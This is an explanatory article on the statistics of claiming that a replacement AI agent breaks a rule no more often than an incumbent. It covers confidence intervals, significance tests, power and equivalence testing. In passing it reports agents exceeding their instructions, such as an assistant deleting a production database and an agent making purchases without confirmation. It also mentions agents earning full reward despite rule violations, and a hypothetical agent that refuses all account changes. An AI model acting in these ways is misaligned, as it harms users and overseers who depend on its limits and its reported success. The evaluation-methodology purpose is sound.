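# Declaring behavioural parity between two AI systems: confidence intervals, tolerance bands and significance tests on violation rates

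## What is compared: two systems, a rule and an evaluation window

Behavioural parity is the claim that two AI systems behave the same in some stated respect. The claim usually comes up when one system is about to replace another. For example, a company that has run a customer-service agent for a year may have to decide whether an agent built on a newer model should get the same access to customers' accounts. For evidence, evaluators usually give both systems a set of tasks, have a grader count how often each one succeeds or breaks a rule, and compare the two percentages.

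The rules can be ordinary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation and an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. According to the paper, both agents had looked capable in internal assessments.

### Two systems and their runs

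The *incumbent*, A, is the system that its owner already trusts, and the *replacement*, B, is the system that may take over from it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that uses tools, makes decisions in a loop and works out for itself how to accomplish a task. Its behaviour therefore depends on the prompt, tools and settings as well as the language model, so A and B each include all of these.

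The guide calls for evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting. One reason is that a model's name does not determine its behaviour. A provider may serve the model at reduced numerical precision or with a faulty configuration, and this may barely show in the aggregate results.

According to the guide, the scoring criteria should always be the same for both systems, but the prompts may differ if the purpose of the evaluation calls for it. If B is meant to replace A, B should run with the prompt it will have in service, because customers will use the whole system, including the prompt. If B does badly under a prompt that engineers tuned for A, and the company means to keep that prompt, the result correctly reflects how B would behave in service.

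A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. The guide calls the task a test item and the attempt a trial. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs by the same system at the same task can end differently.

### Turning a rule into a yes or no

An *invariant* is a rule that the system must keep in every run. In the running example, the invariant is that the system never changes an account without the customer's confirmation. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, has a similar rule, which requires the agent to list the details of any action that updates the database and get an explicit yes before taking it.

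A grader has to apply such a rule to a whole conversation and return one answer, kept or violated. This requires deciding beforehand what counts as confirmation and how to count repeated violations. Under the τ²-Bench policy, a customer who opens with "please cancel my order" has not confirmed the cancellation, because the agent has not yet listed anything. Three unconfirmed changes in one conversation count as one violation in a rate per run.

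The *violation rate* is the share of runs that break the invariant, and the *pass rate* is the share of runs that succeed at the task. A single run can do both. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, computes success from the state of the database at the end of the conversation and from what the agent told the user. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent can earn full reward for a return it issued without the user's explicit confirmation. Such a return breaks the rule but leaves the database in the expected state, so equal pass rates are not evidence of equal violation rates.

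*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the consultancy Accenture, gives one formal way to get from a rule to an outcome. A run is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, where the state includes the conversation so far. A *hard invariant* is a true-or-false test on the state that must hold at every step, and one failure breaches the contract. The account rule can be written as a hard invariant requiring that, for every account change in the record, the conversation contains an earlier yes from the customer. A *soft invariant*, such as a professional tone, may fail briefly if the agent recovers. The contract can also put hard and soft constraints on actions, such as a spending limit.

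Since no language model complies with certainty, Bhardwaj defines compliance by probabilities. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over a session of T steps if, given a valid starting state, two conditions hold:

- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold falls below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or higher within k steps.

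With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one of the ten at any time, and if it breaks two it has three steps to get back within that limit. Only the first condition matters for the account rule, and if that rule is the contract's only hard constraint, the condition requires a true violation rate of at most 1 − p. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, which caps the rate at 1%.

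This threshold applies to a single system, but parity compares two. Agents with true violation rates of 0.1% and 0.9% both meet it, though one breaks the rule nine times as often as the other. Two agents with true rates of 5% both fail it, even though their violation rates are equal.

A violation rate depends on whether violations are counted per step or per run. Bhardwaj's benchmark consists of 200 synthetic traces, most of them built to contain breaches. Calculating from the published domain averages, about 94% of hard constraints held at a given step, averaged over all the traces. Yet 117 of the 200 traces contained at least one hard breach. Longer runs are also more likely to contain a breach. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without a lapse only 37% of the time. If B needs more steps than A for the same task, its rate per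 run can be higher even though its rate per step is the same. The running example uses rates per run because a run is what a customer experiences.

Rabanser and colleagues count in the same way. Their compliance score is the share of tasks in which a language model judge finds no violation of any listed constraint. If the list contains a single rule, the score is one minus the violation rate. They score the severity of violations separately. The violation rate ignores severity, so an unconfirmed change to a delivery note and an unconfirmed closure of an account each add one to the count.

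### The evaluation window and the running example

The *evaluation window* is the set of tasks, the number of runs and the period over which the evaluator measures the rates. The evaluator writes it down before the first run that counts. The International Network's guide describes such preregistration as best practice and recommends labels that distinguish debugging runs from final ones. Without these labels, an evaluator could decide after the fact which runs belonged to the test.

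In the running example, A and B each do 2,000 tasks, one run per task. A breaks the account rule in 20 runs, a violation rate of 1.0%. B breaks it in 26, a rate of 1.3%. The difference is 0.3 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between rates. B's count is also 30% higher than A's, which sounds worse but describes the same results.

Saying that system B behaves the same as system A can mean at least three things. The two systems may break the rule equally often over tasks of this kind. They may break it on the same tasks. Or their output distributions may be equal, so that for every prompt B gives each possible response with the same probability as A. A pair of violation rates is direct evidence only about the first meaning. Even for that meaning, exact equality is unnecessary, and the practical claim is that the difference in rates lies within a *tolerance band*, the largest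 difference that the people responsible agreed beforehand to count as parity.

### Sampling error, intervals and tests

Suppose A's true violation rate, the one it would show over an endless supply of such tasks, is exactly 1.0%. A window of 2,000 tasks would then yield 20 violations on average. The count would fall between 12 and 28 in about 95% of windows, and would be 26 or more in roughly one window out of nine. A could therefore match B's result by luck alone. *Sampling error* is this gap between the observed rate and the true one, caused only by which runs happened to fall in the window.

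The *standard error* is its typical size. For an observed rate r over n independent runs it is approximately

√(r(1 − r)/n),

which gives 0.222 pp for A and 0.253 pp for B. For the difference between two independent rates, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root: 0.337 pp. The observed difference of 0.3 pp is smaller than its own standard error.

These formulas assume that the runs do not influence one another and that A and B are tested on separately drawn tasks. If both are tested on the same 2,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference requires a different formula.

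A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.337, or from −0.36 pp to +0.96 pp.

The interval runs from B being better than A by about a third of a percentage point to B being worse by almost a full point, which would be nearly double A's observed rate. The 95% means that, over many repeated windows, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

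A significance test begins by assuming a *null hypothesis*, here that A and B have the same true violation rate. The best estimate of that shared rate comes from pooling all the runs, which gives 46 violations in 4,000, or 1.15%. The standard error of the difference is again 0.337 pp, so the observed difference is 0.89 standard errors from zero. The *p-value*, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a difference at least this large in either direction, is 0.37.

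The *significance level* is the p-value threshold that the evaluator sets in advance, by convention 0.05. It is also how often the test will give a significant result when the two systems do not differ. The p-value of 0.37 is above 0.05, so the difference between A and B is not statistically significant.

People often misunderstand these definitions. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the same misreadings among students, researchers and professionals, including those with advanced statistical training. One is the inverse probability fallacy, which here would mean reading the p-value of 0.37 as the probability that A and B have equal rates. The calculation cannot give that probability because it assumes that the rates are equal.

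*Power* is the probability that a test returns a positive verdict when some stated alternative is true. For the test just described, the positive verdict is "the rates differ". If the true rates were the observed 1.0% and 1.3%, a window of 2,000 runs per system would produce a significant difference only about 14% of the time. If B's true rate were 2.0%, twice A's, the figure would be about 74%. A statement that a test "has 80% power" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

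### These tasks, or tasks like them

So far "the true rate" has meant the rate over an endless supply of similar tasks. An evaluator might instead want to know how often A would break the rule if it repeated these same 2,000 tasks many times. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separate these two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, report NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of test items, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. They define these terms for the share of correct answers, but the same distinction applies to violation rates.

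The second target has the wider interval because it has a second source of random variation. On fixed tasks, only the system's own randomness varies between repetitions. For the wider population, the sample of tasks varies too, and another sample might have contained more of the awkward conversations in which agents break the rule.

The size of the gap depends on how violations spread over tasks. Let task i have its own violation probability qᵢ, and let the system do each of n tasks K times. The squared standard error for the population is then approximately

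(average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))/(nK) + (variance of qᵢ between tasks)/n.

For the fixed tasks the second term drops out. Here are three ways in which A could come to a true rate of 1.0% with one run per task:

| How the violations spread | Standard error, these 2,000 tasks | Standard error, population of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every task carries a 1% risk | 0.22 pp | 0.22 pp |
| 40 tasks carry a 50% risk, the others none | 0.16 pp | 0.22 pp |
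| 20 tasks always end in a violation, the others never | 0 | 0.22 pp |

In the last row, repeating the same tasks gives exactly 20 violations every time, but the evaluator still does not know how many violation-causing tasks the next 2,000 customers will bring. More runs per task help only up to a point, after which the evaluator needs new tasks. In the middle row, ten runs of each task cut the first standard error from 0.16 to 0.05 pp, but the second only from 0.22 to 0.16 pp.

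The distinction can change a verdict. NIST's *New Report*, an overview published alongside AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The overview also includes a real example similar to the one in the table. The tested models averaged about 83% on both of two groups of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent on each single question about tables than on each one about arguments, but varied more from question to question.

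Keller and colleagues estimate the two components with generalized linear mixed models, regression models that give each question its own difficulty. In their evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, which the method lets an evaluator partly check.

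Intervals based on the simple formula √(r(1 − r)/n) are valid for the population but too wide for the fixed set, so the interval from −0.36 to +0.96 pp applies to the population. The population is normally the right target for a replacement decision, since future customers will bring new tasks. But the interval holds for those customers only as far as the 2,000 tasks resemble a random sample of what they will ask. If an engineer picked the tasks for their difficulty, the interval describes a population of difficult tasks. An evaluator who wants the narrower interval for the fixed set has to run at least some tasks more than once, because one run per task cannot separate variation in the system from variation between tasks.

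## Why a non-significant difference does not show parity

In the running example, the test of equal violation rates gave a p-value of 0.37. Neither this nor any other p-value above 0.05 shows that the two agents behave the same, though a manager is likely to conclude that they do if an evaluator reports "no significant difference between A and B".

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning is:

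1. The test assumed that A and B have the same true violation rate.
2. The observed difference was too small to reject that assumption at the 0.05 level.
3. Therefore A and B have the same true violation rate.

Both premises are true in the running example, but the step from 2 to 3 is faulty. A significant result counts against equal rates because a difference that large would rarely occur if the rates were equal. This reasoning does not work in reverse. A small observed difference is common when the rates are equal, but also when they differ moderately and the window is small. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the test would probably have rejected equality if the rates had differed by an amount that matters. The p-value does not supply this premise. As Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, it can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis.

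The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value exceeds 0.05, because such a trial has usually only failed to find evidence of a difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

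That trial had a 5% chance of a significant result whether the difference its investigators cared about was real or the treatments were equal. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in either case, so it gave the investigators no evidence about which was true.

A long run of non-significant results can be just as misleading. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a statistically significant effect. When pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Doctors were slow to recognise the value of the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials had been non-significant.

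### A window of 200 tasks

Suppose the company gives each agent only 200 tasks. A breaks the account rule twice (1.0%) and B breaks it six times (3.0%). The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, so the evaluator uses *Fisher's exact test*. This test takes the eight violations as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them between the agents at least as unevenly as 2 to 6. The p-value is 0.28, so the difference is not significant.

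The simple 95% interval for the difference is

2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.40, or from −0.7 pp to +4.7 pp.

This interval runs from B being slightly better than A to B making about one extra unconfirmed account change per 21 conversations.

The same data also fail to reject the hypothesis that B's true rate is exactly 4 points higher than A's. The observed difference of 2 points is halfway between 0 and 4, so the simple test gives a p-value of 0.15 whether the null hypothesis is a difference of 0 or of 4 points. If failing to reject a hypothesis proved it, these 400 runs would prove both that the agents' rates are equal and that B's is 4 points higher.

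Suppose the company had decided before the test that a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 3% would disqualify B. With 200 tasks per agent, the simple test would detect that rise only about 30% of the time, and Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts, about 17% of the time. An evaluator who accepts non-significance as parity would therefore approve B in at least seven windows out of ten, even if its violation rate were three times as high.

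### Fewer tasks make this "parity" easier to obtain

With the same true rates of 1% and 3%, the chance of wrongly approving B depends on the size of the window. These figures are for the simple test:

| Tasks per agent | Chance of "no significant difference" |
|---|---|
| 200 | 70% |
| 500 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% |

The problem is worse with fewer tasks. With 50 tasks per agent, A could keep the rule every time and B could break it in five tasks, a rate of 10%, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.056, which is not significant at the 5% level. With three tasks per agent, no result can be significant, because the p-value would be 0.10 even if A kept the rule in all three and B broke it in all three. An evaluator who treated non-significance as parity could therefore declare parity between any two systems by running only three tasks per agent.

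If a non-significant difference counts as parity, someone who hopes to show parity has a reason to collect less data, whereas someone who hopes to show that B is better than A has a reason to collect more, because a real difference is more likely to reach significance in a larger sample. A stricter significance level also makes parity easier to claim. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 protects against false claims of a difference, but it also lets more real differences pass as "not significant".

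### The wording of system cards

AI companies publish a *system card*, a report on safety testing, with many of their new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced, in eight categories of disallowed content. The prompts are deliberately difficult, and the score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy. The card describes the new model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content.

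Four of the scores show what "comparable" covers under this definition:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 pp | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 pp | No |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 pp | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 pp | No |

The drop on hate is larger than the drop on sexual content, but only the drop on sexual content is significant. The number of prompts and how often the two models disagreed on them can explain this. As a result, "comparable" describes both a drop of 0.6 points and a drop of 7.7 points.

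The card does not give the number of prompts per category, but the extremism scores fit a set of 53, since 50/53 is 0.943. If OpenAI ran each of 53 prompts once, the old model passed them all and the new one failed three. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. The p-value is the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way, 0.25. If the new model had failed five of the 53 prompts (9.4%), the p-value would have been 0.06, still above 0.05. On these assumptions, the 95% interval for the new model's failure rate on such prompts runs from about 1% to 16%.

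OpenAI names its test, prints the scores and marks the two regressions that reached significance, so readers can see what "comparable" means. On simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. In the card, OpenAI calls this regression not statistically significant, but adds that it saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and would keep monitoring after launch. The lack of statistical significance cannot support a claim of parity, but the online experiments could if OpenAI published their size and an interval for the difference.

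Later cards use similar wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the new models as generally on par with their predecessors on image inputs and adds that minor regressions "are not statistically significant". For one comparison on simulated ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI used a looser significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. Both choices make a real regression easier to detect, which is sensible if the concern is missing one, but a non-significant result still does not establish equality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise dismisses a regression on hateful image inputs as not statistically significant. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to regressions that a test failed to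 confirm.

People who promote better statistics also make this error. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing language models and applies it to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Chandrahas concludes that such an analysis shows how many rank differences "are noise". One of the three is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Without the correction, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 points. The evidence is too weak to be sure of the ranking, but it favours a real lead rather than no difference.

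### Overlapping intervals

Some evaluators skip the test and compare the two systems' confidence intervals. If the intervals overlap, they conclude that the systems do not differ. OpenAI reasons this way about a measure of gender bias, on which GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and its predecessor 0.0072 (lower is better). According to the card, OpenAI detected no statistically meaningful difference "as their confidence intervals overlap".

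Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test even for detecting differences. Suppose that over 2,000 tasks each, A breaks the account rule 20 times and B 36 times. Their 95% intervals overlap, at 0.56% to 1.44% for A and 1.22% to 2.38% for B. Yet the difference of 0.8 percentage points has a p-value of 0.03, and its 95% interval, 0.07 to 1.53 points, excludes zero.

If both rates have a standard error s, their 95% confidence intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. A difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. Treating overlap as parity repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as parity, but with a less sensitive test. The correct interval to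 check is the one for the difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends using that interval to support a claim that one system is better than another.

### Power computed after the fact

Evaluators sometimes try to rescue a non-significant result by calculating the test's power from the observed difference. They take the two observed rates as the true ones and ask how often the test would have given a significant result. This looks like a check on the missing premise, but it adds nothing to the p-value. If the observed difference is z standard errors from zero, its "observed power" at the 0.05 level is approximately

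Φ(z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96 and so to an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.15 always gives about 30%, and a p-value of 0.37 about 14%. Every non-significant result has an observed power below roughly one half, whatever the size of the window.

Calculating observed power can also mislead people about the strength of the evidence. A non-significant result with 45% observed power has a smaller p-value than one with 10%, and so is stronger evidence against equal rates. Yet someone who believes that high power makes non-significance more convincing would put more trust in the result with 45%.

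Power is informative about parity only if the alternative is chosen independently of the data. The 30% power for the 200-task window is legitimate because the company had decided beforehand that a rise from 1% to 3% would disqualify B. If the evaluator had picked those rates because they were the observed ones, the power would only have restated the p-value. The 14% power for the main running example was calculated from the observed rates in this way, so it is no evidence about whether A and B differ.

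### When non-significance is informative

A defender of the original argument can reply that all these examples involve weak tests. If a test would almost certainly have detected a difference, not finding one is good evidence that none exists.

This defence is correct but limited. With 2,000 tasks per agent and a violation rate of 1% for A, the simple test would give a non-significant result in 95% of windows if B's rate were also 1%, but in only about 0.5% if B's rate were 3%. Such a result is therefore strong evidence against a true rate of 3%. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* also supports the defence. It examined 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On average the evidence for no effect was strong, but it varied widely between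 results, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

But the 2,000-task test has such high power only against large differences. Its power is about 74% against a rise from 1% to 2%, and only about 30% against a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A non-significant result that nearly rules out a tripling of the violation rate is therefore only weak evidence against a 50% increase. To argue for parity from high power, the evaluator has to name the smallest difference that matters, which is most of what declaring a tolerance band requires, and show that the test had high power to detect it.

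Once the data are in, the interval answers the question more directly and more precisely. Consider two possible outcomes of the 2,000-task window, with 20 violations by A in both:

| Violations by B | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.37 | −0.36 to +0.96 pp |
| 32 | 0.09 | −0.10 to +1.30 pp |

Neither difference is significant. The evaluator calculated the power before the runs, so it was the same in both cases, 74% against a doubling of the rate (a difference of 1.0 pp). Only the first interval excludes a difference that large. Power is the chance of detecting a given difference with a window of this size, while the interval also uses the data observed in that window. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, made this point about a trial of adenoid removal in children with ear infections. The investigators concluded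 that the operation was not effective, but their 95% interval was compatible with an absolute risk reduction of 18%.

### How common the undecided case is

A non-significant result can mean that the data show the two systems to be close, or that they are inconclusive. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, an article on brief counselling for drinkers, calls the first evidence of absence and the second absence of evidence, and points out that a conventional significance test cannot distinguish them.

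Singh (2026), in the preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, separated them on a large scale. A compressed model typically stores its weights at lower numerical precision to run on less hardware, and its makers often describe it as equivalent to the original. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from published evaluations, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark task. One collection covers community-made versions of models from 2023, and the other covers compressed versions of Llama 3.1 released by Neural Magic, now part of Red Hat.

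For each comparison, Singh tested whether accuracy differed significantly. He also ran TOST, the standard equivalence test, to see whether the data showed the difference to be smaller than 2 pp. His published totals imply the following breakdown:

| Verdict | Community models (1,398) | Vendor models (309) |
|---|---|---|
| Different, not shown equivalent | 363 (26.0%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Equivalent within 2 pp, no significant difference | 60 (4.3%) | 50 (16.2%) |
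| Both different and equivalent | 8 (0.6%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The eleven comparisons in the third row are not contradictions. A difference of 1 pp with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 pp is clearly above zero and below 2 pp.

An evaluator who treated non-significance as parity would have passed 1,027 of the community models' comparisons and 290 of the vendor's. The equivalence test supports parity for only 60 of the 1,027 (6%) and 50 of the 290 (17%). The vendor's models had changed less from their originals, so a smaller share of their comparisons showed significant differences, but a larger share was undecided. As replacements become more similar to the systems they replace, a test for differences passes more of them, including many whose evaluations were too small to establish equivalence.

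These shares describe two collections of public results, many of them from small test sets, and they concern accuracy rather than rule violations. The share in the undecided row would also fall if the tolerance band were wider than 2 pp and rise if it were narrower.

Singh says an evaluator with an inconclusive result can run more items, widen the band and state the one used, or report the difference with its interval without certifying equivalence. Under the third option, the report for the 200-task window would state that B's violation rate was 2.0 pp higher than A's, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +4.7 pp, and that the data are insufficient to determine whether the two agents are at parity.

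## Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test by assuming that the violation rates of A and B differ by at least the margin. The evaluator may declare parity only if the data contradict that assumption. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, the test "shifts the burden of proof". A window that is too small therefore makes parity harder to claim, rather than easier as in an ordinary significance test.

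The standard equivalence test comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug delivers about as much active ingredient into the blood as the original, and both too little and too much count as failures. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, argued for testing these two failures separately, a procedure called TOST, for "two one-sided tests".

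### The two hypotheses and the decision rule

Let Δ be B's true violation rate minus A's, d the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin, so that the tolerance band runs from −m to +m. If Δ lies outside the band, B is either too much worse than A or too much better. TOST tests each possibility at the 5% level:

| Possibility | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Test statistic | Reject the null if |
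|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is too much worse | Δ ≥ m | Δ < m | (d − m)/SE | statistic ≤ −1.645 |
| B is too much better | Δ ≤ −m | Δ > −m | (d + m)/SE | statistic ≥ 1.645 |

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases, so each one-sided test uses 1.645 as its critical value at the 5% level. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both tests reject. The larger of the two p-values therefore determines the outcome, and software such as the marginaleffects package, documented in *Equivalence Tests*, reports it as the p-value for equivalence.

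*Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (Pareek, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) uses the unpooled standard error for a difference between two rates, because the null hypothesis is no longer that the rates are equal. The unpooled standard error estimates each system's variance from its own runs.

In the running example, with the two sets of runs treated as independent samples, d is 0.3 pp and SE is 0.337 pp. A margin of 1 pp gives

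- too much worse: (0.3 − 1)/0.337 = −2.08, p = 0.019
- too much better: (0.3 + 1)/0.337 = 3.86, p < 0.001

Both tests reject their null hypotheses, so A and B are equivalent within a margin of ±1 pp. With a margin of 0.5 pp, the statistics are −0.59 (p = 0.28) and 2.37 (p = 0.009). The data rule out that B is better by half a point or more, but not that it is worse by that much, so the result is inconclusive. The ordinary test's p-value is 0.37 for both margins because the test does not use a margin.

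Because the verdict depends on the margin, some evaluators report results at several margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested 28 pairs of AI models at ±5 percentage points and repeated the tests at ±3 and ±7. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of language models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten were at 0.03. Reporting several margins is informative if the evaluator has specified in advance which one decides the verdict.

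### Why the test uses a 90% interval

Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, call the confidence interval the simplest way to demonstrate equivalence. TOST gives the same verdict as an interval, which one can see by rearranging its two conditions:

(d − m)/SE ≤ −1.645 means d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m,

(d + m)/SE ≥ 1.645 means d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m.

The left-hand sides are the upper and lower limits of the 90% confidence interval for Δ. TOST at the 5% level therefore declares equivalence exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the band. In the running example, this interval is −0.25 to +0.85 pp, which fits inside ±1 pp but not inside ±0.5 pp. An evaluator who requires the 95% interval to fit is doing both tests at the 2.5% level.

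TOST needs no correction for using two tests at 5%, because it declares parity only when both reject. Multiple tests raise the chance of a false positive when any one significant result is enough for a claim. Suppose B is in truth worse by exactly m. The test for "too much worse" then wrongly rejects 5% of the time, and requiring the other test to reject as well can only lower that figure. The same holds if B is better by m. Since B cannot be both too much worse and too much better, the chance of false parity is at most 5%, as far as the normal approximation holds. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses the concept to unify the theory of such trials.

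Berger and Hsu also warn that a 5% equivalence test does not always correspond to a 90% interval. It does here because the interval misses the true difference 5% of the time on each side. An interval that ended below the true difference 9% of the time and started above it 1% of the time would also have 90% coverage, but an evaluator who used it would falsely declare parity in 9% of windows when B was worse by m. They describe 95% intervals that match the test. Extending the 90% interval to include zero, where necessary, gives one such interval. If Δ is positive, this interval can miss it only by ending too low, which happens 5% of the time.

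The upper limit of 0.85 pp is also the smallest margin at which the running example would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest passing margin for its own data instead of fixing a margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same, but cautions that such numbers are "exclusion bounds", not declarations of equivalence. Any data set passes at some margin, so a test cannot fail if its margin is taken from the data. One of that paper's bounds, calculated from 33 observations, is ±0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive because the bound is too wide to be useful.

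Declaring a margin beforehand seems to be rare. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

### Small windows and the power approach

Before TOST became standard, drug companies usually tested for a difference at the 0.05 level. If the result was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference of m, they claimed equivalence. Schuirmann calls this the power approach and shows that it can make equivalence harder to claim from a more precise study.

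Suppose the margin is 1 pp and each agent does 2,500 tasks, with 25 violations by A and 39 by B. The difference of 0.56 pp is not significant (p = 0.08), and the power to detect a rise from 1% to 2% is about 83%, so a company using the power approach would declare equivalence. If it ran 10,000 tasks per agent and observed the same rates, with 100 and 156 violations, the difference would be significant and the company could no longer declare equivalence, although the evidence that B is within 1 pp of A would be much stronger. Under TOST, only the larger sample shows equivalence, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.08 pp with 2,500 tasks per agent and from 0.30 to 0.82 pp with 10,000. Schuirmann also found that the power approach's rate of false parity can approach 20% in large studies.

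A window whose estimate is too imprecise cannot pass TOST. The 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard errors wide, so it fits into the band only if the standard error is below m/1.645. For a margin of 0.5 pp that limit is 0.304 pp, and the running example's standard error is above it, at 0.337 pp. Even if A and B had each broken the rule 20 times, the interval would have been −0.52 to +0.52 pp, which is still wider than the band. At violation rates near 1%, the company needs more than 2,000 tasks per agent to show equivalence at ±0.5 pp. If neither agent breaks the rule, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and the test passes at any margin. That result should not be relied on, so small counts call for better intervals.

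Some statisticians object that TOST is too cautious with imprecise data. Its chance of passing falls to zero as the standard error grows, even if the two systems are identical, so its actual error rate can be well below the allowed 5%. Berger and Hsu derive a more powerful test for drug trials. But any test that passes data TOST would fail must sometimes declare equivalence when the 90% interval extends beyond the band. That is hard to defend to a manager who can see from the interval that B may be worse by more than the margin.

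### When one side is enough

A company would rarely object if a replacement broke the account rule less often than the incumbent, so it can usually drop the test for "too much better" and keep the one for "too much worse". This is a *non-inferiority test*. B passes if the upper limit of the interval lies below m, regardless of the lower limit. In the running example, B is non-inferior at a margin of 1 pp, with the same p-value of 0.019. For pass rates, where higher is better, the direction reverses, and B's rate must not be lower than A's by m or more.

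Non-inferiority tests suit most violation rates, but a sudden fall in violations can be a symptom of another problem. For example, an agent that refuses to change any account will never change one without confirmation. Suppose B breaks the rule twice in 2,000 tasks and A breaks it 20 times. The 90% interval for B's rate minus A's is −1.28 to −0.52 pp, so B is easily non-inferior. B fails the equivalence test at ±1 pp because the interval extends below −1 pp, so the company should look at what B did in the other 1,998 tasks.

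If A's true rate is 1.0%, B's rate can be at most 1 pp lower, so a band with its lower edge at −1 pp could never establish that B had improved too much. Schuirmann's version of the test allows different limits on the two sides. With a band from −0.5 to +1 pp, the whole interval lies below the band, which is evidence that the rate fell by more than the company was prepared to accept without an explanation.

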